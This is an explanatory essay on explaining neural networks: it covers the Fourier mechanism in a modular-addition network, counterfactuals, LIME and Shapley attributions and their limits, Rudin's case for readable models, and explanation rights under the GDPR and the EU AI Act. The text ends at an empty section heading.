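Each *k* is a frequency. At frequency 1, an hour on the seven-hour clock is a seventh of a turn, at frequency 2 it is two sevenths, and so on. A cosine equals 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and is less than 1 otherwise. If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *P*, so every cosine is 1 and the score equals the number of frequencies. If *c* is wrong and *P* is prime, every cosine is less than 1 at any frequency from 1 to *P* − 1, so the right answer always has the highest score.

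For example, take modulus 7, *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

| Candidate *c* | 9 − *c* | Cosine at frequency 1 | At frequency 2 | At frequency 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
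| 5 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets the same three cosines in some order, and they add up to −0.5. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle balance at its centre, so their cosines add up to 0. One of the seven cosines is 1, so the other six add up to −1. Those six are the same three cosines, each appearing twice.

A single frequency would be enough if the network's arithmetic were perfect. With modulus 113, however, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, and a small error could put a wrong answer ahead. A wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another, so adding frequencies widens the gap. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

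The network has no built-in cosine function, so it has to get these scores from simpler steps. Its first layer works like a table that holds the cosine and sine of each number's angle at each frequency. The middle layers then combine the entries for *a* and *b*. If their angles at one frequency are *A* and *B*, two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

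cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

In the example, at frequency 1, the cosines of *A* and *B* are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of two sevenths of a turn, the angle for 2.

The last step compares this angle with the angle *C* of each candidate, using a third identity:

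cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

Since *C* doesn't depend on *a* or *b*, its cosine and sine can be fixed weights. The network then only has to multiply by these weights and add up the results.

Nanda and colleagues found these quantities inside the network. The weights from its middle layer to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. The formulas for cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*) account for 93% to 98% of the variation in the middle layer's output along these patterns, and the sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

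A pattern might be present without affecting the answers, so the researchers also ran ablations. An ablation involves removing or replacing part of a network and measuring how its loss changes. The loss is lower when the network gives the right answers more confidently.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the middle layer's 512 neurons with simple formulas in one frequency | 0.00000025 |
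| Keep only the part of the neurons' activity that matches cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*) | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the middle layer's output along the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten patterns this network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

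This is strong evidence that the network uses the method, but the table also shows that the method doesn't describe the network exactly. Several of the simplified versions have a lower loss than the original, so the formulas describe a cleaner computation than the one the network learned. They also leave out the 79 neurons that didn't fit well. Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse engineered the algorithm, which is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean everything the network does.

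Reading the mechanism also helped to explain the training. Once the researchers knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could trace how these developed. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The circular method then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay, a part of the update rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. Stein and Raidl would still not count this as understanding the training, because they require foresight, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the improvement would come.

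*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) offers a different kind of explanation, in which a family of circuits that memorises competes with a more efficient family that generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this as non-ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised measure, not a part of the network. It could still be a good explanation of grokking, so the four marks are better read as defining a field than as a test of quality.

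Other researchers have found similar mechanisms in related networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach from modular addition to other mathematical operations. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) covers sums of more than two numbers, but says that how transformers do modular addition is still hard to understand fully, particularly in theory. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities. These results make it unlikely that the 2023 network was a fluke, but they all concern tasks with an exact mathematical structure.

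### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the clock and shows that very similar networks often learn another method, the pizza. Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The clock method adds the two angles, which requires multiplying quantities for *a* by quantities for *b*. The pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which requires only an average. On the seven-hour clock, the pairs 5 and 4, 6 and 3, 0 and 2, and 1 and 1 all add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the seven possible sums has its own line, so the line that contains the midpoint determines the answer.

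The method a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between positions in the input. As these vary, the change from one method to the other is sharp. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once, and some learn even more complex solutions.

So an engineer who knows the task, the data, the objective and the update rule doesn't yet know the mechanism. A defender of Lillicrap and Kording could reply that width and attention strength are also part of the training procedure, but the researchers had to train the networks and look inside them to find out which settings lead to which method.

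The finding also counts against the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) defends a version of that claim, arguing that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.

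In one pizza network, which adds modulo 59, the activations of neurons with frequency 15 repeat about every 3.93 numbers. A neuron that responds strongly to one number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. These neurons narrow the answer down to roughly every fourth number, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further. On this account, clock and pizza networks combine *a* and *b* differently but single out the answer in the same way.

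### What counts as the mechanism

Clock and pizza networks have different mechanisms by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of faithfulness, which requires each stage of an explanation to match the network's activations. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation, and they apply their standard to the algorithm. The remainder account is still true of both networks, just as petrol and diesel engines are both internal combustion engines although they ignite their fuel differently.

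A related doubt is about precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". The sum of cosines leaves 5% of the variation in the addition network's scores unexplained. Someone who has to guarantee the network's behaviour can't ignore that 5%, although someone who only wants to know how it adds can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the best explanation depends partly on what people want to do with it. Explanations still aren't arbitrary, because once people choose a precision, experiments determine whether an explanation meets it.

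The tools also rely on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder is built on the assumption that only a few features are active at once and that they add together in a simple way, so researchers who use one will tend to find features like that. For the curve detectors, three methods have produced three different lists of parts, and a sceptic could say that the parts come from the methods and not from the network.

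Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a partial answer, based on criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and changing the pattern can make the network mistake one input for another. The ten patterns in the addition network clearly meet the second criterion, because removing them ruined its performance. All three methods indicate that the network represents the angle of curves, but they divide that representation up differently. The sceptic therefore has a good case against any particular list of parts, but a weak case against the claim that the network contains something to describe.

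It can also be hard to name what a neuron detects. *Curve Detectors* describes a neuron in a later layer that seems to detect upward curves but also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so one could equally call it a detector of tilted circles. The paper acknowledges that such judgements can be subjective. The word "detector" also suggests a purpose, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude from mechanistic explanation. Describing only the weights would avoid the problem, but it would leave us with a long list of numbers again, since names like "curve" make the description short enough to understand.

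Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that reading a model may not be enough to explain the system around it, since several AI systems working together might behave in ways that no study of a single model would reveal. They also accept that detailed explanations may be hard to turn into more general ones.

They say that the whole field depends on a conjecture, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Curves and modular addition are favourable cases because people already knew the geometry of curves and the trigonometry of rotations, and so could recognise what they found. There is no neat formula for the shape of a handwritten digit. In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had failed to understand even small networks that recognise such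 digits. When the network had no hidden layer between its input and output, they could see which pixels counted for and against each digit. When they added one hidden layer, its neurons seemed inscrutable.

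## The view that single decisions can be explained without opening the model

An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her a loan may not need to know how the lender's model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of telling her that she was refused because she earns £30,000 and would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. The lender can check this by running the model again with the higher income, without examining the model's weights.

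Lillicrap and Kording hoped to understand networks through their training, and Olah and colleagues through their circuits. A third view is that we can explain a decision without knowing the mechanism behind it. Wachter and colleagues say that an explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

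Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out that such methods work with any kind of model, so a lender could use the same method to compare several models. The best-known methods are counterfactual explanations, LIME and Shapley values.

### Counterfactual explanations

When Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, they hold every other variable constant.

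Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant by adding her income in thousands of pounds to five times her years in her job, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for one year scores 35. She would reach 50 with an income of £45,000, with three more years in the job, or with £10,000 more and one more year. Which change is smallest depends on how many pounds of income we treat as equal to a year in the job, which the model doesn't determine. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

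*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) warns that people who have to make a change may judge the effort differently from the model's designers. It draws on a study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, and recommends measures of effort that vary from person to person.

A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. If our applicant moves to a new job that pays £45,000, her years in the job fall to zero, her score is 45, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was correct because it held her years in the job constant, but moving to a new job changes both her income and her years in the job. Wachter and colleagues suggest counterfactuals that change several variables at once to describe a situation that could really occur.

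### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a decision by building a simple copy of the model that only has to be accurate near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which for a text classifier goes as follows:

1. Describe the text by which words are present.
2. Make many altered versions by deleting words at random.
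3. Run the model on each version and record its output.
4. Give each version a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a formula that adds up a number for each word, using only a few words, so that it matches the model's outputs as well as possible on the versions with large weights.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. Formally, if *f* is the model and *g* the simple copy, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

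L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here Ω measures how complicated *g* is, and L measures how badly *g* approximates *f*. L is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs, each multiplied by a weight π = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right about 94% of messages it had not seen in training. But LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This supports the view that we can explain decisions from outside, because LIME exposed a problem that the accuracy figure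 did not reveal, and nobody had to look at the classifier's weights.

An explanation can refer only to the features it is built from. LIME explains images by hiding patches of them, so it cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", an example Ribeiro and colleagues give, because no patch is responsible for the tone of the whole image. A model may also be so irregular, even close to the case being explained, that no simple formula approximates it well, although LIME can measure how poor the approximation is.

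### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP, with inputs as the players and the output as the winnings. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

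*S* stands for each possible set of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the output when *i* joins *S*. So we reveal the inputs one by one, note how much the output changes when we reveal *i*, and average over all the orders.

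Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties together. The numbers add up to the model's output minus its starting value, absent inputs get zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much, whatever the other inputs are. LIME usually lacks at least one of these properties because its users choose the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that would make LIME's fitted formula produce Shapley values.

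Shapley values depend on the starting value, so the same decision can have more than one set of them. For a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and whose inputs are independent, an input's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value, which acts as the starting value. The attributions given earlier for the two-pixel detector, −30 and +110, assume a starting point of two black pixels. If we start from two pixels of brightness 100, the left gets −1 × (30 − 100) = +70 and the right gets +10. Both pairs add up to 80, but the left pixel counts against an edge in the first and is the main evidence for one in the second.

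The credit an explanation gives each input also depends on how we fill in unknown inputs. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have high incomes and all live in one postcode, while the rest live elsewhere. The model approves applicants with high incomes and ignores postcodes. Before we know anything about an applicant, the chance of approval is 0.5. If we fill in unknown inputs by drawing them independently, an approved applicant's income gets the remaining 0.5 and her postcode gets nothing. If we instead infer unknown inputs from known ones, the postcode reveals the income, so each gets 0.25.

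*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. The first runs the model on combinations of inputs that never arise, such as a low-income applicant in the rich postcode. The second can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but the standard software method samples inputs in the first way. If a lender is accused of discriminating by postcode and its model doesn't use postcode, the lender would prefer the first because it gives postcode no credit.

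### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose an applicant has a steady income and a clean credit history. One lender approves applicants who meet both conditions, and another approves applicants who meet either. Both lenders approve her. We then compare her with someone who meets neither condition.

Under the first rule, revealing her income first changes nothing, and revealing her history then changes the output from 0 to 1, so history gets all the credit for the change. If we reveal her history first, income gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each gets one half. Under the second rule, whichever condition we reveal first changes the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the average is again one half each. But if she lost her job, the first lender would refuse her and the second would still approve her.

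A third rule, "approve if both or neither", would be absurd for a lender, but a trained model could learn something like it. The table gives each condition's Shapley value and the number LIME assigns it when set to ignore the distant case where both conditions are missing.

| Rule | Shapley value of each condition | LIME, close neighbourhood | If she loses one condition | Someone with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
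| Both | 1/2 | 1 | Refused | Refused |
| Either | 1/2 | 0 | Approved | Refused |
| Both or neither | 0 | 1 | Refused | Approved |

Attributions therefore don't determine the mechanism, or even what would change the decision. Under the third rule, both conditions get an attribution of zero, although losing either one would reverse the outcome. Counterfactuals distinguish the first rule from the second, and so do sufficient reasons, which are sets of input values that fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. But the smallest change that reverses her approval is the same under the first and third rules, so her counterfactual explanation would not show that the third lender also approves people with no income and a bad history.

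The same limit applies to any method that uses only a model's answers. The clock and pizza networks add numbers in different ways, but where both give the right sum, such a method can't distinguish them. This limit doesn't affect an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know how the model will treat other applicants.

### Do the explanations depend on the model?

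A saliency map is an attribution for an image, usually drawn as a picture in which the important pixels are bright. When the map of a bird photograph is bright over the bird, a reader may conclude that the network relied on the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

They first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to over 95% accuracy on them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so it must have memorised the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network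 trained on the correct labels.

Gradients and GradCAM passed the test, since their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Gradients measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes very slightly, and GradCAM measures how strongly the output depends on different regions in a late layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because they produced nearly the same maps even when the weights were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained network nor training data.

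Integrated Gradients is a popular method that adds up the gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a person could still see the bird in the method's maps, because the method multiplies the gradients by the photograph's pixel values. But the signs of the numbers in the maps, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer had any relation to the originals.

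These tests can show that a method fails, but passing them is weak evidence that it works, because a method that depends on the weights might still misdescribe how the network uses them.

### A proof that attributions can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attributions can answer practical questions, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise her score. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline. A linear method treats each input separately when the model adds up a separate effect for each input.

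A model with one input illustrates the cause of the problem. Suppose an applicant earns £50,000 and the baseline income is £20,000. Two models both give a score of 40 at the baseline and 60 at her income. In the first, the score rises steadily with income, even beyond £50,000. In the second, it rises to 70 at £40,000 and then falls. Completeness requires that her income be credited with +20 in both cases, but earning more would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second.

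Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the score is rising or falling. If she always answers "rising", she is right about every rising model and no falling one. If she tosses a coin, she is right about half of each. In both cases, her success rates on rising and falling models add up to 100%. By the theorem, no way of using the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

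A guarantee has to hold for every model, including strange ones that no training procedure would produce, so the theorem alone doesn't show that attributions usually fail. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues study a family of simple one-input formulas, *ax*<sup>*n*</sup> − *x* with *a* drawn at random. They prove that, for one choice of case and baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also run experiments on eight standard datasets.

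For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. They tested whether each method could find which direction to move an input to raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case with one input moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on all of them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

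A defender of Shapley values could reply that they were never meant to answer these questions, because they compare a case with a baseline and the experiment tested small changes nearby. That is right about the mathematics, but people do use the values to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the results. The third rule in the table shows how that inference can go wrong.

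The results of Bilodeau and colleagues also support part of the view they seem to contradict. The right answers in the experiment came from running the model repeatedly, without opening it, and the researchers recommend this approach once a user has decided what she wants to know. It is a mistake to expect one list of numbers to answer every question about a decision.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. For the lender who requires both conditions, the pair would get all the credit, which describes the rule better than giving each condition half.

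### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their jobs. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal for which two explanations disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing.

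The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On a network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches in similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is the same order and 0 is no relation), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

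Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to graduate students, researchers and engineers, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of answers about how they settle such conflicts, people gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the table of loan rules, LIME and Shapley values give different numbers for the same decision, and both are right, because LIME describes small changes from the applicant's case and Shapley values describe the whole path from the baseline. But people given a bar chart labelled "importance" can't tell which of these it shows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, says there is no true attribution to measure the methods against.

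Disagreement can also come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different kinds of models have different attributions even when they make the same predictions. Shapley values with a fixed baseline depend only on a model's outputs, so two models that agreed on every possible input would get the same values. But models that agree on all the real cases can still differ on the artificial combinations of feature values that the method tests. If a lender replaced its model with another that made the same decisions, applicants could therefore get different reasons.

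### Tests with known answers

Researchers can work around the lack of a true attribution by building cases in which they know what changed. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with small hand-made models whose correct attributions follow from their formulas, though these attributions still depend on the baseline.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) tests SHAP on features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from a model's internal activity, rather than on the model's raw inputs. In each of 100 pairs of nearly identical inputs, an edit had inserted or removed something, so the researchers knew which features should matter. They scored each method by how well it ranked those features above others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

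| Method | Edit inserted something | Edit removed something |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the single case | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP averaged over cases | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| The classifier's own weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

SHAP was clearly useful for insertions but almost useless for removals, possibly because attributions describe what is present in a case and reveal little about what is missing. If so, this would be a serious weakness for credit decisions, where applicants are often refused because of something they lack. But 100 pairs on one task can't show that this holds in general.

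An explanation can also describe the model correctly without helping anyone understand it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) divided people into four groups, who saw a model's predictions with no explanation, with importance scores, with an ordinary counterfactual, or with a counterfactual that gave a range of values. Only the last group understood the model significantly better than the group that got no explanation. A range may help because "any income from £45,000 to £60,000" gives people more information about the rule than "£45,000".

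Explanations can make people worse at spotting errors. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study of over 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues. People who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, and their final decisions were no more accurate.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

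In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build models that are readable from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She thinks explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm in areas such as criminal justice and health care. With a readable model, such as the rule "approve if both conditions hold", a lender can explain a decision by telling the applicant the rule.

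Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented one of the explanation methods, concede that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model. Lundberg and Lee, who invented another, say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. So a short explanation of an opaque model will usually be wrong about some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether their case is one of them.

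Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that under this rule such decisions would rarely, if ever, involve opaque models. This is partly because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the opaque model. A lender who tried a hundred readable models and found them all less accurate would still not have proved that every other readable model is less accurate too.

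The usual reply is that opaque models are more accurate, but how much more depends on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes. The comparison includes two traditional readable models, a decision tree and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The better of these two came within 0.05 of the best opaque model on five datasets and fell behind it by about 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

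*XNNTab* also presents a neural network built to be readable, which came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six of the seven datasets and within 0.07 on the other. The researchers tested their own method and decided what counted as readable. But if the result holds up, a neural network doesn't have to be opaque, and Rudin's rule would be easier to follow than her critics suppose.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 tasks in drug research in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but the difference was limited. It also describes a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. The second study also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain, which is a different objection to Rudin. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly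 say that nobody can follow a simple sum with hundreds or thousands of terms.

Rudin's case is strong for loans and parole, where the inputs are a few dozen facts in a table. If using a readable model would lower a bank's accuracy score by 0.02, the bank has a weak excuse for refusing people on grounds that nobody can state. The case is much weaker for photographs and text, where the inputs are pixels or words. A short rule about single pixels, for example, couldn't find a tumour.

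### What the law requires

Lawyers have argued about a similar distinction since the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi separated explanations of system functionality, which describe how an automated system works in general, from explanations of specific decisions, which give the reasons in one person's case. They argued that the GDPR gave people no right to the second kind. Wachter and colleagues repeated this claim later that year, and said companies should give people counterfactuals whether or not the law required it.

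The most important provision is Article 15(1)(h). It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences (Antunes, 2025). "The logic involved" could easily mean only how the system works in general.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that narrow reading on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet gave her only limited explanations and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

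The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or authority can examine the material in private. The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

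So the court, like Wachter and colleagues, thinks that a person can understand a decision without seeing the model. But it also asks for the principles that the company actually applied, which the company may not know if it used a neural network. Attributions would be a poor substitute. Suppose a lender refuses someone who has neither a steady income nor a clean credit history, and tells her that each counted for half of the refusal. The attributions would be the same whether she had to fix both problems or only one, so she wouldn't know what to do next or whether the lender had applied its own rule correctly.

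Some of the experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR demands of explanations, had similar doubts about SHAP charts, calling them uninformative or potentially misleading. Others found them useful. One expert thought customers could use such a chart to contest a decision even if they didn't understand the chart, because they would at least know where to ask further questions.

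Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 also covers decisions by officials who rely on a system's output.

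It is less clear whether people can use this right yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date the right would start to apply. A few days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for credit scoring. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone still apply from 2 August. Article 86 is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so it has probably applied since then, but it may be hard to enforce before the rules about those systems take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* also records a grace period for the duty to inform people that such a system was involved, and people who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

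In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but it doesn't require them to publish their scoring models. A lender can take those reasons directly from a readable model. If the model is opaque, the lender has to produce them with methods like the ones above, and the baseline it chooses may determine which reasons the applicant hears.

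## The view that tested reliability can stand in for explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both drugs because patients who take them do better. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) cites the philosopher Alex London, who pointed out in 2019 that many common treatments work through mechanisms that patients, doctors and researchers don't fully understand. If it is acceptable to use a drug without fully understanding it, the same may be true of a network that reads scans. On this view, people who have tested a model thoroughly can rely on its decisions without being able to explain them.

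### The argument from medicine

The argument is strongest where explanations have misled people. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements got cancer and died more often than those who were not.

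Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but medical researchers seldom know that much. Between 2006 and 2015, about half the drugs that reached the last phase of clinical trials failed there, although their developers had reasons to think they would work. In a field like this, a good trial is usually better evidence than a plausible mechanism, so refusing to use a model until someone explains it would favor the weaker evidence.

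Insisting on a readable model could also lead to deaths. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a tumour, and that an opaque model finds 950 of the tumours while a readable one finds 900. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses 50 more tumours. Rudin would say that such gaps are rare, but her argument is much weaker for scans than for tables of data.

Outcomes for patients, though, depend on how well doctors do with the model's help. If doctors dismissed one in ten of the opaque model's correct warnings because they couldn't see the reason for them, they would catch only 855 tumours, and the readable model might do better. But explanations can also lead people to accept wrong advice, as Bansal's study found. A trial could settle which effect is larger, and someone who trusts in testing would recommend one anyway.

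Most models go through less strict tests than drugs do, which weakens the comparison between them. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so if the treated patients do better, the drug is very probably the cause. Most tests of a model only compare its answers with the labels on old cases. They show that the answers match the labels, but not that patients do better when doctors use the model. To be as well supported as aspirin, a model would need to go through a trial in real hospitals, against the doctors or methods it is meant to replace. So the argument from medicine supports an opaque model only if it has passed such a trial.

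### Trusting a reliable process

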